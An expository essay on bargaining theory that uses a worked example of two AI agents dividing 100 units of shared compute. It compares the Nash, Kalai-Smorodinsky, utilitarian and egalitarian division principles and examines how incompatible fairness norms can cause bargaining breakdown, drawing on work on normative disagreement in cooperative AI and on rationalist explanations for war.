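# Incompatible fairness norms as a cause of bargaining breakdown between agents

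## Bargaining problems and principles for dividing a surplus

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies benefits two parties can get only if they agree how to share them, as when an employer negotiates with a union or two states draw up a treaty. Several deals would leave both sides better off than no deal, but the sides rank these deals differently and sometimes fail to agree on any. One possible reason is that they hold incompatible fairness norms. A fairness norm is a principle of division that an agent treats as binding on both parties. If one side thinks both should gain equally and the other thinks resources should go wherever they do the most good, each may sincerely reject the other's offer as unfair, leaving them without a deal.

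The same could happen between machines. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) raises the concern that companies might separately train AI systems to negotiate for them without first settling which idea of fairness the systems should follow. It is unclear, though, whether clashing norms are a distinct cause of bargaining failure or a known cause under a new name. Making progress on this question requires some theory and a numerical example.

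### The bargaining problem

The modern theory goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two individuals who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". If only one deal were possible, there would be nothing to bargain over. Nash reduced the situation to a feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs (one for each party) that some agreement would produce, and a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they don't agree. The theory leaves out everything else, so a wage dispute and a border dispute with the same payoffs count as the same problem. Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that either party can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing, whereas an agreement requires both.

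Suppose agents A and B can run their programs on a shared cluster with 100 units of compute (processing capacity), provided they agree on who gets how much. If they don't agree, neither gets any. A's payoff is simply the number of units it receives. B's payoff is 8 times the square root of its number of units, so B has strongly diminishing returns: the first 25 units are worth 40 to B, and the other 75 together are worth only another 40. If b is the number of units that go to B, and A takes the rest, then

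A's payoff = 100 − b

B's payoff = 8√b

The disagreement point is (0, 0), with A's payoff written first. A can get at most 100 and B at most 80. The agents cannot pay each other.

Payoffs here are utilities, meaning numbers that represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences between gambles. An agreement can itself be a gamble. A and B could toss a coin for the whole cluster, which gives them expected payoffs of 50 and 40. But a plain split of 50 units each gives A the same 50 and gives B 56.6. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The coin toss is therefore inefficient, as is any deal that leaves units idle, while every split that uses all 100 units is efficient. The payoffs from these splits form a curve from (100, 0) to (0, 80), which economists call the efficient frontier.

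### The demand game and the puzzle

We have not yet described how A and B reach a deal. Nash proposed a very simple procedure in a follow-up paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), which was published in a journal in 1953. In what economists now call the Nash demand game, both players state their demands simultaneously. If the demands fit inside the feasible set, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. So if A asks for 60 units and B for 35, each gets its demand and 5 units go to waste. If A asks for 60 and B for 45, the demands add up to more than is available and both get nothing.

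Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that game theory predicts very little about this game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player would do better by changing its own strategy alone. Demands of 84 units for A and 16 for B are an equilibrium, because A gets nothing if it asks for more and gets less if it asks for less. So are demands of 60 and 40, and every other pair that adds up to 100. Some equilibria also end in disagreement. If both players demand all 100 units, A gains nothing by lowering its demand, because B's demand leaves nothing for A.

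A and B know each other's payoffs, can sign a binding deal, and can divide the compute as finely as they like. Why would they ever end up at (0, 0), when a 60–40 split would have given them 60 and 50.6? Bargaining theorists use "breakdown" to mean ending at the disagreement point when some agreement was better for everyone, and it looks like a plain mistake. It cannot happen in Nash's first paper, where he assumes that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes, and holds that two such people "would simply agree".

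Binmore and colleagues doubt the assumption that rational, informed parties always reach the frontier. They describe a game in which the players take turns making offers, and each loses the same small fixed amount for every round that passes without a deal. Both players know everything about the game, and neither can make empty threats. Yet in some equilibria they turn down offers before they settle, and the loss from delay need not vanish when the rounds become very short. Although this is delay rather than outright breakdown, it is enough to refute the assumption. The better-known explanations, such as those in the bargaining model of war, instead drop one of the puzzle's conditions.

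### Four principles of division

A division principle, which economists call a bargaining solution, is a rule that picks one outcome in any bargaining problem. One can read it as a prediction of what bargainers will do or, as Kıbrıs notes, as a recommendation an arbitrator might make. A fairness norm is closer to a recommendation. Four principles dominate the literature. In the formulas below, x and y are the payoffs of A and B, and dA and dB are their disagreement payoffs, both 0 in the example.

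The **utilitarian** principle maximises the total, x + y. It directs resources to where they do the most good, regardless of who receives them. In the example, the total is 100 − b + 8√b. Giving B one more unit lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by about 4/√b, so the total is highest when these are equal, at √b = 4. B then gets 16 units, and the payoffs are 84 for A and 32 for B.

The **Nash** principle maximises the product of the gains, (x − dA)(y − dB). The product is zero if either party gains nothing, so the principle rules out the most lopsided deals. Under this principle, a shift from A to B is worth making as long as it raises B's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers A's. When B has b units, one more unit for B lowers A's payoff by a fraction 1/(100 − b) and raises B's by a fraction 1/(2b). These are equal when 100 − b = 2b, so B gets 33.3 units, and the payoffs are 66.7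 for A and 46.2 for B.

The **Kalai-Smorodinsky** principle looks at the most that each party could hope for. Call these best payoffs mA and mB, where the best payoff for one party must still leave the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. The principle picks the efficient outcome at which

(x − dA)/(mA − dA) = (y − dB)/(mB − dB)

so that each side gets the same fraction of its best possible gain. In the example this means (100 − b)/100 = 8√b/80. If s is the common fraction, then √b = 10s, and the equation becomes 1 − s² = s, which gives s = 0.618. B gets 38.2 units, and the payoffs are 61.8 and 49.4.

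The **egalitarian** principle holds that neither party should gain more from the deal than the other, so it picks the highest outcome at which the gains are equal, x − dA = y − dB. Here that means 100 − b = 8√b. Substituting r = √b gives r² + 8r − 100 = 0, whose positive solution is r = −4 + √116, or about 6.77. B gets 45.8 units, and both payoffs are 54.2.

| Principle | B's units | Payoffs (A, B) | Sum | Product | Fraction of best possible payoff (A, B) |
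|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 16 | 84, 32 | 116 | 2,688 | 84%, 40% |
| Nash | 33.3 | 66.7, 46.2 | 112.9 | 3,079 | 67%, 58% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38.2 | 61.8, 49.4 | 111.2 | 3,056 | 62%, 62% |
| Egalitarian | 45.8 | 54.2, 54.2 | 108.3 | 2,934 | 54%, 68% |

B's share nearly triples between the top row and the bottom one, although all four splits are efficient. The principles diverge in this way only when the parties are asymmetric. If both agents had B's payoff function, all four principles would give them 50 units each. Stastny and colleagues make the same point about bargaining problems in general: every impartial standard can select the same symmetric outcome when the problem is symmetric, and serious difficulties arise only when it is not.

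### What each principle gives up

Economists compare division principles using axioms, which are general properties that one might want a principle to have. They largely accept two of these, efficiency and symmetry, but dispute the others. Efficiency requires the outcome to lie on the frontier, and symmetry requires equal payoffs when the problem looks the same from both sides.

Scale invariance requires that the division stay the same when an agent's utility is multiplied by a positive constant. Utilities have no natural unit, so writing B's payoff as 16√b instead of 8√b doesn't change B's preferences, including its preferences over gambles. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky principles satisfy scale invariance, so B still gets 33.3 units under Nash and 38.2 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. The utilitarian and egalitarian principles violate it. Doubling the payoff raises B's utilitarian share from 16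 to 64 units, because B now seems to gain more from each unit of compute, and lowers its egalitarian share from 45.8 to 23.1, because B now needs less compute to match A's gain.

These two principles make sense only if payoffs are comparable between agents, meaning there is a fact about whether one point of payoff to A counts for as much as one point to B. Sometimes this is unproblematic, such as when both payoffs are profits in dollars, but it is much less clear what the common unit would be for two agents with quite different aims.

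The conflict may go away if payoffs are money that the parties can hand to each other. Nash observed that the solution is then to make the total as large as possible and share the profit equally. In the example, A and B would give B 16 units for a total of 116, and A would then pay B 26, leaving each with 58. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian principles give the same result, and a utilitarian has no objection because the total is as high as it can be. The four answers differ partly because the example rules out such payments.

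Contraction independence is harder to judge. If the parties settle on a deal and then learn that some deals they hadn't chosen were never available, the axiom requires them to stick with their deal. Nash proved that the Nash principle is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. The proof starts by choosing the units of payoff so that the point with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). The frontier has slope −1 there, so the whole feasible set lies on or below the line on which the two payoffs add up to 2. A larger, symmetric feasible set can contain the original one and also stop at this line. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution for the larger set must be (1, 1). The original set is the larger one with some unchosen options removed, so by contraction independence its solution is also (1, 1).

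Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the first three axioms and replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, an agent should not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other party's best possible payoff stays the same.

The Nash principle violates this. Suppose B's software can at first use no more than 50 units and yields a payoff of about 1.13 per unit. B then improves the software so that b units yield 8√b. B now does at least as well as before with any number of units, and A's best possible payoff is still 100. Yet under the Nash principle, B's share drops from 50 units to 33.3 and its payoff from 56.6 to 46.2. Under the utilitarian principle, B's payoff drops to 32. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle, it rises from 37.7 to 49.4.

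The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle gives up contraction independence. Suppose the operator of the cluster forbids A to have more than 70 units. The principle had given A only 61.8, so that division is still allowed. But the ban lowers A's best possible payoff from 100 to 70, and A's share falls to 49.7. Whether this is unfair to A depends on whether one thinks a party's prospects should matter even when nobody expects them to come true. Lifting the ban would cut B's payoff from 56.8 to 49.4, so under this principle expanding what is possible can leave somebody worse off. Stastny and colleagues credit the principle with protection against this in a summary table, but that is correct only for the narrower property of individual monotonicity.

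Under the egalitarian principle, no expansion of the feasible set hurts anyone. Its drawbacks are that it requires comparing the agents' payoffs and can waste resources. If B had no use for more than 14 units and could never get a payoff above 30, strictly equal gains would limit A to 30 as well and leave most of the cluster idle. Stastny and colleagues avoid this waste by applying the principle only to efficient outcomes.

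The utilitarian principle does not depend on the disagreement point. If B could get 40 elsewhere, the largest total would still come from giving B 16 units, worth 32 to B, so B would do better to walk away. If the choice is restricted to deals that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, B gets 25 units, worth exactly 40, and gains nothing from the bargain.

Only the Nash principle satisfies all four of Nash's axioms, and it violates individual monotonicity, so no principle can have all five properties.

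### Why rationality does not settle the choice

The axioms do not force two rational agents to adopt the same principle, because an agent can reject any of the disputed ones without contradicting itself. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, recalls that Nash had misgivings about contraction independence, and that Luce and Raiffa criticised it in 1957 because the options that disappear may all have favoured the same party, as with the 70-unit ban. An egalitarian can also consistently reject scale invariance, because egalitarians believe in comparisons between A's payoff and B's that are meaningless under the axiom.

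The other approach is to derive a principle from self-interested play, as Nash tried to do with the demand game. Suppose the players are slightly unsure where the feasible set ends, so that demands slightly beyond it might still succeed. Each player must weigh a bigger demand against a smaller chance of getting it. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria with any chance of agreement converge to the Nash division. This seems to solve the problem of multiple equilibria, and for decades most theorists accepted that it did.

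Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, found that other divisions pass the same kind of test if the uncertainty weighs more heavily on one player than on the other. The result is then a weighted Nash solution, which maximises the product of A's gain raised to the power α and B's gain raised to the power 1 − α. B gets the utilitarian 16 units when α = 0.72 and the egalitarian 45.8 when α = 0.37. Nash's method singles out Nash's division only if one assumes symmetry at the start, and Duman and Trockel remark that symmetry itself needs a justification such as equity or justice. The argument therefore relies on a judgment about fairness, which it was supposed to avoid.

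More realistic procedures run into a similar difficulty. In the game of alternating offers, which Rubinstein analysed in 1982, the players take turns proposing a split, and under fairly mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium with credible threats. If the players settle because each refusal carries a small risk that talks collapse, the outcome approaches the Nash division. If they settle because they are impatient, the more patient player gets more. For example, when two players split a dollar and offers follow each other quickly, a player who discounts the future half as fast as the other gets two thirds of it. The impatient player has little reason to call this split fair, even though hard-headed bargainers may well agree to it, and Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has little bearing on what a just agreement is. In a different procedure, due to Moulin, the players bid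 for the right to make the first proposal, and the outcome is the Kalai-Smorodinsky division instead.

In a 1986 game by van Damme, which Kıbrıs describes, each player announces a principle for dividing the surplus. If the two principles conflict, the feasible set shrinks so that neither player can get more than its own principle awarded it, and the players apply their principles again to what is left. For a large class of principles, the only equilibrium is for both players to announce the Nash principle. This result applies to agents who choose a principle for what it earns them, but an agent with a fairness norm has not chosen it for that reason. The plain demand game also has nothing like the shrinking feasible set to make conflicting claims converge.

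*On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) asks which division a society could uphold as a norm at the lowest cost, and the answer depends on how the norm is enforced. Suppose that either party can try to grab everything, and that the other catches the attempt with some fixed probability, in which case the grabber gets nothing. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky split of the cluster, a probability of 0.38 is enough to deter both A and B. The Nash split requires 0.42 to deter B, the egalitarian split 0.46 to deter A, and the utilitarian split 0.60 to deter B. The Kalai-Smorodinsky norm therefore has the lowest cost under this kind of enforcement. In another of Tatur's cases, cheats face a fixed monetary penalty, and the lowest-cost norm is an equal split of the money itself, whatever the money is worth to each party. Other assumptions about enforcement yield the Nash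 division.

If norms come about roughly this way, sensible agents with different histories will hold different norms. Suppose A comes from a society that relies on catching cheats, B comes from one that relies on fines, and both carry their norms over to the cluster. A will then think it is owed 61.8 units and B will think it is owed 50, but only 100 are available.

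## How clashing division principles produce breakdown

An agent that thinks it is owed 61.8 units and an agent that thinks it is owed 50 can still reach a deal, if one of them settles for less than it thinks fair. A clash of fairness norms leads to breakdown only when four conditions hold together:

1. The parties hold different division principles, and these pick different outcomes in the case at hand. This is normative disagreement.
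2. Each party takes its demand from its own principle.
3. The demands are jointly infeasible, meaning there is not enough to meet them all.
4. The parties insist. To insist is to refuse an agreement that beats the disagreement point because it falls short of one's demand.

Suppose A holds the Nash principle and B holds the egalitarian one. A demands 66.7 units of the cluster and B demands 45.8, a total of 112.5, which is more than is available. If neither lowers its demand, both get nothing, although either principle would have given each of them a payoff of at least 46.

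If B also held the Nash principle, it would ask for 33.3 units and the demands would fit exactly. Sharing a principle prevents the clash as long as the principle leaves both parties better off than no deal. The utilitarian principle sometimes doesn't, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this as the reason theorists do not usually count it as a bargaining solution.

The second condition distinguishes this failure from ordinary greed. Two agents with no views about fairness might each hold out for 70 units. They would also get nothing, but no change in anyone's idea of fairness would have produced a deal. Conversely, A might believe that 66.7 units is fair but ask for only 50 because it wants an agreement.

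To see why the third condition matters, suppose A and B swap principles. A now follows the egalitarian principle and asks for 54.2 units, while B follows the Nash principle and asks for 33.3. They disagree about fairness as much as before, but their demands total 87.5 units, so each gets what it asked for. The other 12.5 units go unused, which is wasteful because either agent could have used them, but bargaining does not break down.

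One flexible party is enough to prevent breakdown, provided it can give up the whole 12.5 units by which the two demands exceed the amount available. Suppose B asks for 45.8 units but would accept 33.3 if pressed, because 33.3 units are worth 46.2 to it and failing to agree is worth zero. A then gets the 66.7 units it demands.

### Which pairs of principles clash

With four principles and two agents, there are 16 pairs. The table gives the total units the agents ask for under each pair, with each agent's demand in brackets.

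| A's principle | B utilitarian (16) | B Nash (33.3) | B Kalai-Smorodinsky (38.2) | B egalitarian (45.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (84) | 100, match | 117.3, clash | 122.2, clash | 129.8, clash |
| Nash (66.7) | 82.7, unclaimed units | 100, match | 104.9, clash | 112.5, clash |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (61.8) | 77.8, unclaimed units | 95.1, unclaimed units | 100, match | 107.6, clash |
| Egalitarian (54.2) | 70.2, unclaimed units | 87.5, unclaimed units | 92.4, unclaimed units | 100, match |

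Four pairs match, six clash and six leave units unclaimed. The rows run from the principle best for A to the one best for B. The demands clash whenever each agent holds the one of the two principles that is better for itself.

Clashes and unclaimed units occur in equal numbers because each pair of principles that pick different efficient splits can produce one of each. One split must give A more, and the other must give B more. When each agent holds the principle that favours it, their claims add up to more than there is to divide. When they trade principles, their claims fall short by the same amount, as with 112.5 and 87.5. If chance decided who held which principle, only half of all mismatches would clash, but the assignment may not be random. Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, set aside the case in which both sides claim too little, because they believe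 people rarely judge fairness against their own interest.

### How firmly the parties must insist

So far insistence has been all or nothing. Birkeland and Tungodden allow for degrees. In their model, two people divide a sum of 1. Each has a share s that he or she considers fair, and a weight β on fairness. A person who receives the share x gets

utility = x − β(x − s)²

and no deal is worth 0. With β = 0, a person accepts any positive share. As β grows, the smallest acceptable share rises towards s. It follows that if the two fair shares add up to more than 1, and both people care enough about fairness, there is no division that both will accept. If the fair shares add up to exactly 1, both always accept the fair division, however large the weights.

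Birkeland and Tungodden give the example of two executives who have to share a bonus. One produced four fifths of the output and thinks the bonus should be divided by output. The other's output sold at a much higher price and brought in three quarters of the revenue, and this executive thinks the bonus should be divided by revenue. The first therefore considers 0.8 of the bonus a fair share, and the second 0.75. With a weight of 8 on fairness, the smallest shares they accept are 0.54 and 0.50, which add up to more than the whole bonus, so they can't reach a deal. Birkeland and Tungodden point out that 8 is not extreme, as experimenters have estimated average weights of 6.0 and 7.7. They conclude that for reasonable values the model predicts disagreement between people with incompatible views.

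That conclusion is too strong. At a weight of 8, someone who thinks an equal split is fair will accept as little as 0.30, which leaves room for a deal with either executive even though the fair shares add up to 1.3 or 1.25. At a weight of 6.0, the two executives could also agree with each other, because the smallest shares they would accept fall to 0.51 and 0.47. The clash between A and B over the cluster is much milder than any of these. If we treat the units as shares in this model and ignore B's diminishing returns, the weight on fairness would have to reach about 127 before fair shares of 66.7 and 45.8 units became irreconcilable. So in this model, parties who care moderately about fairness can still reach a deal when their norms clash moderately, and a small clash prevents a deal only when the parties care about little except fairness.

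The model also includes a person's dislike of unfairness in their utility. Someone who rejects an unfair share then gets what they prefer, so one has to measure the loss from breakdown in money or compute.

Near-absolute insistence is easier to imagine in someone who acts under instructions. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes an agent whose board of directors has authorised it to pay no more than $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months. If the seller is similarly committed to accepting no less than $19,000, there is no sale. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues use this case as their model for machine learning systems in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021. Training may build into a system a particular trade-off between its owner's goals and other people's, and the system cannot contact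 its owner for permission to accept a different one.

### Demand games and matching games

The swapped pair avoided breakdown because in the demand game, any two demands succeed if they add up to no more than the amount available. In a matching game, the parties succeed only if they choose the same thing, so they can fail even when each asks for less.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes two kinds of game. In a demand game over $100, 36 of the 40 people in his informal sample claimed $50. Coordination was harder in a matching game, where two people must each choose heads or tails without communicating. If both choose heads, one gets $3 and the other $2. If both choose tails, the amounts are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Heads was chosen by 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other, so random pairs with one person from each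 role would have matched only about 58% of the time. A player who generously chose the side that favoured the other person could still leave both with nothing.

A division problem can also require the two claims to match. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders each send troops to occupy part of a map, and both want territory but neither wants a fight. If the lines they choose overlap, the troops fight. If the lines leave a noticeable gap, Schelling assumes the situation is unstable and the troops fight then too. The cluster would work like this if its operator released compute only after receiving two identical contracts. The 6 pairs of principles that leave units unclaimed would then fail along with the 6 that clash, and only 4 of the 16 pairs would succeed.

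Stastny and colleagues' simplest example of normative disagreement is Bach or Stravinsky, a standard matching game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In the asymmetric version, A and B receive the following payoffs.

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents go to Bach, their gains total 5, compared with 4 for Stravinsky, so a utilitarian chooses Bach. An egalitarian chooses Stravinsky because it gives both agents equal gains. If one agent is a utilitarian and the other an egalitarian, they go to different concerts and get nothing, regardless of which agent holds which principle.

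The Nash principle selects a coin toss that both agents can see, because its expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, which is higher than for either concert. The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle selects the same coin toss, because 3 is three quarters of A's best payoff and 1.5 is three quarters of B's. Agents following these two principles would therefore agree here, although they clash or waste compute on the cluster. Holding different principles is a normative disagreement only when the principles select different outcomes.

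### Normative disagreement as a conflict between welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues express principles as welfare functions. A welfare function scores every outcome, for example by the sum of the payoffs or by the smaller of the two gains, and whoever holds it favours the outcome with the highest score. In their setting, two companies each choose a welfare function and work out a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises it. A policy is a complete plan of how to act in any situation the game may reach. Each company then deploys its own half of its pair, so the two policies played against each other may come from different pairs.

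They use the term normative disagreement when the companies have trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. In an appendix, they consider pairs of functions that always produce an inefficient outcome when each company maximises a different one, whichever maximising policies the companies use. The 2021 working draft uses essentially the same condition. By this standard, unclaimed units also count as a failure, so 12 of the 16 pairs on the cluster would fail. It seems better to distinguish breakdown from waste, since agents that have left 12.5 units idle already have a deal and need only divide the remainder.

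Stastny and colleagues also suggest that normative disagreement comes in degrees, and they illustrate this with the difference between the highest utilitarian score and the highest egalitarian score. On the cluster this difference is 116 − 54.2, or 61.8. It is a poor measure of disagreement, because it would still be 56.6 if both agents had B's payoff function and so had nothing to disagree about. The number of units by which the demands overshoot, such as 12.5, is a better measure of how far apart the parties are.

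Symmetric games, in which every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b) has a mirror image (b, a), largely escape the problem. Suppose the payoffs are 3 and 2 if both players choose Bach, and 2 and 3 if both choose Stravinsky. A coin toss that both can see then gives each player 2.5 on average, and none of the four principles gives either player a reason to object to it. Stastny and colleagues go further and hold that every impartial welfare function recommends the coin toss. A welfare function is impartial if exchanging the players' payoffs leaves the score the same. Their claim is not quite right, because a utilitarian is indifferent between the coin toss and either concert, all of which give a total of 5. A function that counts only the better-off player's payoff is also impartial, and it scores either concert above the coin toss.

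Symmetry helps much less if the players have no shared coin to flip. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each chooses at random, picking its own favourite more often, and has an expected payoff of 1.2. Each would do better if they met at the concert it likes less. The players can therefore agree completely on what is fair and still fail to coordinate.

Even in asymmetric games, impartiality rules out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues compare an equilibrium with payoffs (1, 11) to one with payoffs (15, 10). B prefers the first, but they call that equilibrium unreasonable because no impartial welfare function would choose it. An impartial function gives (15, 10) the same score as (10, 15), which is better than (1, 11) for both players. Any impartial function that favours improvements for everyone must therefore rank (15, 10) above (1, 11), so B cannot defend its preference with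 a principle that would also apply if the roles were reversed.

This argument depends on what the players can get without a deal. If B had an outside option worth 9.5, the equilibrium (15, 10) would give A and B gains of 15 and 0.5, and (1, 11) would give them gains of 1 and 1.5. An egalitarian would then prefer (1, 11), because the smaller gain there is 1 instead of 0.5.

The same argument cannot decide between (4, 1) and (2, 2), because neither beats the other when the payoffs are swapped. On the cluster, it excludes every split that gives B more than 45.8 units. For example, giving B 60 units yields payoffs of 40 for A and 62 for B, while giving B 38 units yields 62 for A and 49.3 for B. Moving from the first split to the second raises the lower payoff by 9.3 and leaves the higher one unchanged. A split that gives B fewer than 16 units has both a smaller total and a lower minimum payoff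 than the utilitarian split, so only somebody who positively likes inequality could defend it. The remaining splits, which give B between 16 and 45.8 units, include those chosen by all four principles. Within this range, giving B more raises the lower payoff but reduces the total, and impartial people can weigh these two effects differently.

### The most that mismatched agents can get

Stastny and colleagues derive an upper limit on how well two agents can do when they follow different principles. The derivation assumes that each principle recommends an equilibrium, and in the demand game every efficient split is one. If A holds principle p and B holds principle q, then VA(p, q) is A's payoff when A plays its half of the p equilibrium and B plays its half of the q equilibrium, and VB(p, q) is B's payoff.

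By the definition of an equilibrium, A's best reply to B's half of the q equilibrium is its own half. A plays its half of p instead, so it cannot do any better than that:

VA(p, q) ≤ VA(q, q)

The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives

VB(p, q) ≤ VB(p, p)

Neither agent gets more than the other's principle would have given it. When A follows the Nash principle and B follows the egalitarian one, A can get at most 54.2, its payoff at the egalitarian split, and B can get at most 46.2, its payoff at the Nash split. In the demand game, both get nothing. An agent certain that its opponent would never concede could not gain by insisting, so insistence is the part of the failure that most needs explaining.

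The paper states a stronger version of the limit, that an agent gets no more than the smaller of its payoffs under the two principles. This follows if each agent holds the principle that favours it, because the other agent's principle then gives it the smaller payoff. It also holds in the demand game, where nobody receives more than it asks for. But it is false in general, as the following game shows.

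| | B plays the utilitarian policy | B plays the egalitarian policy |
|---|---|---|
| A plays the utilitarian policy | 2, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A plays the egalitarian policy | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The outcomes (2, 5) and (3, 3), with A's payoff listed first, are both equilibria. The first has the larger total and the second has equal payoffs. If A is the utilitarian and B the egalitarian, each holds the principle that is better for the other, and both get 2.5. The stronger limit fails because A would get only 2 if both played the utilitarian policy. The weaker limit holds because 2.5 is less than each would get under the other's principle, which is 3 for A and 5 for B.

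Agents can also end up well below either limit, especially if they punish each other. Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a way of behaving, a rule for detecting departures from it, and a punishment for departing. Suppose A and B play the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game repeatedly. A follows a utilitarian norm, under which both should always choose Bach, and B follows an egalitarian norm, under which both should always choose Stravinsky. In the first round, A chooses Bach and B chooses Stravinsky, so each sees the other as breaking the norm. Each then punishes the other by permanently making the choice that most limits the other's payoff. For A this is Bach, which holds B to at most 1, and for B it is Stravinsky, which holds A to at most 2. They therefore keep choosing different concerts and get (0, 0) in every round, and each can regard itself as the one enforcing the rules.

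Stastny and colleagues prove a more general version for repeated games. Under certain conditions, each welfare function has a pair of policies that maximises it when they play together, but policies from different pairs punish each other. From some round onwards, neither agent then gets more than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. The result does not imply that every policy will behave this way, but it does imply that a company can train a policy that is ideal by its own standard and performs terribly against one trained to a different standard.

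### One principle with different inputs

Two parties can also clash while holding the same principle if they apply it to different inputs, such as the baseline from which they measure their gains. Suppose A and B are both egalitarians, and another provider has offered A compute worth 20 to it, which lapses if A joins the cluster. A wants to count only what it gains beyond 20. B replies that it turned down an offer of its own to negotiate, so both should start from zero. They agree on all the facts, but equal gains require 66.4 units for A under A's baseline and 45.8 units for B under B's. These demands total 112.2 units, almost the same as when A held the Nash principle.

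A and B may also disagree about whether equality means equal amounts of compute or equal payoffs. If B wants equal amounts, it will ask for 50 units, and if A wants equal payoffs, it will ask for 54.2. Each can sincerely claim to want only equal treatment, but together they ask for 104.2 units when only 100 are available.

A third source of trouble is disagreement over whose contribution counts and how to measure it, as with the two executives. Birkeland and Tungodden treat sharing by output and sharing by revenue as different principles, but one could equally say that the executives agree that rewards should match contributions and measure contributions differently. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling describes how a negotiator can use this ambiguity to free an opponent from a commitment, by arguing that "proportionate contributions" has several meanings and that the opponent could accept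 a different figure without abandoning the principle.

One can usually tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by asking whether the parties' demands would still conflict if both used the same baseline, the same thing to divide and the same measure of contributions. An agent on the Nash principle and an egalitarian would still conflict, but the two egalitarians with different baselines would not. In the executives' case, the answer depends on whether one regards the measure as part of the principle, and I see no deep reason to prefer either description. It matters more whether the disputed input is a fact, because better records can settle how much each executive produced but not whether luck with prices should count.

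The details people are given can also influence which principle they choose. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must raise $25 in tax without communicating. If their contributions fall short, each has to pay the full $25. Of the 16 people in the sample, 12 chose contributions in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead. If the poorer person applies proportionality and offers $10, while the richer one applies equality and offers $12.50, they are $2.50 short and each has to pay $25.

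### How the idea developed

Schelling first treated principles as a bargaining tactic. A union that demands exactly $2.07½ an hour has no obvious reason to refuse $2.02¼. If the same figure follows from a principle, such as a cost-of-living increase, the union has a reason to insist on it. And if the union has defended that principle successfully before, it can make the employer believe that it would rather accept a stalemate than see the principle discredited. Two parties that do this with different principles will deadlock, but Schelling's negotiator adopts a principle because it is useful in bargaining.

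In *The Strategy of Conflict*, principles mainly help people agree. Bargainers need an outcome on which their expectations can converge, and an equal split or a river on a map can serve because it stands out. The argument for it is "If not here, where?" Schelling does not think such outcomes are especially fair. They work partly because they are unique. In one experiment on a map with a single house and many crossroads, the 11 people who went to the house all met, while the 4 who went to crossroads each chose a different one. If several principles of division stand out equally well, bargainers will have the same trouble converging on one.

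Game theorists later studied parties who want to apply different bargaining solutions to the same problem, a subject they call meta-bargaining. An early example is the game in van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), where players announce principles. These must be scale invariant, so neither a utilitarian nor an egalitarian could take part. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's procedure can produce inefficient outcomes and modified it to prevent them. Such procedures turn two conflicting principles into one division, but the parties in a breakdown don't have one.

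In *Bargaining and social norms* (1989), a chapter of *The Cement of Society* about wage bargaining, the social theorist Jon Elster argues that appealing to a norm often makes agreement easier because it picks out one of many possible deals. But when competing norms favour different groups, belief in a norm makes people self-righteous and can lead to an impasse. For example, one union may want equal pay for equal work while another wants equal pay for everyone, whatever their work. In a passage that Birkeland and Tungodden quote, Elster contrasts self-interest, which he considers a mild passion, with honour, which can make people destroy themselves. Parties with opposing norms can compromise only if at least one of them is willing to soften its demands and let self-interest prevail. Elster thought that such conflicts were becoming more frequent, and that bargaining from credible threats would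 often be more likely to produce a deal than appealing to norms. He wished for a social norm against appealing to norms of distribution.

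## Private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes

War poses much the same puzzle as A and B leaving the cluster idle. It is expensive, so both sides would do better to adopt the eventual settlement without fighting first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers three reasons rational leaders might fail to reach such a settlement: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes. These have become the standard explanations, and writers on AI have adopted them. Each can be tested by imagining the suspected cause removed, with everything else unchanged, and checking whether an agreement becomes available. If a clash of fairness norms is really an instance of one of these causes, removing that cause should also remove the clash.

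### War as a costly lottery

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a territory, which they can divide however they like. Either can start a fight instead of agreeing, and the winner takes everything. A wins with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. A's expected payoff from fighting is therefore 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, and B's is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 is better for both than fighting.

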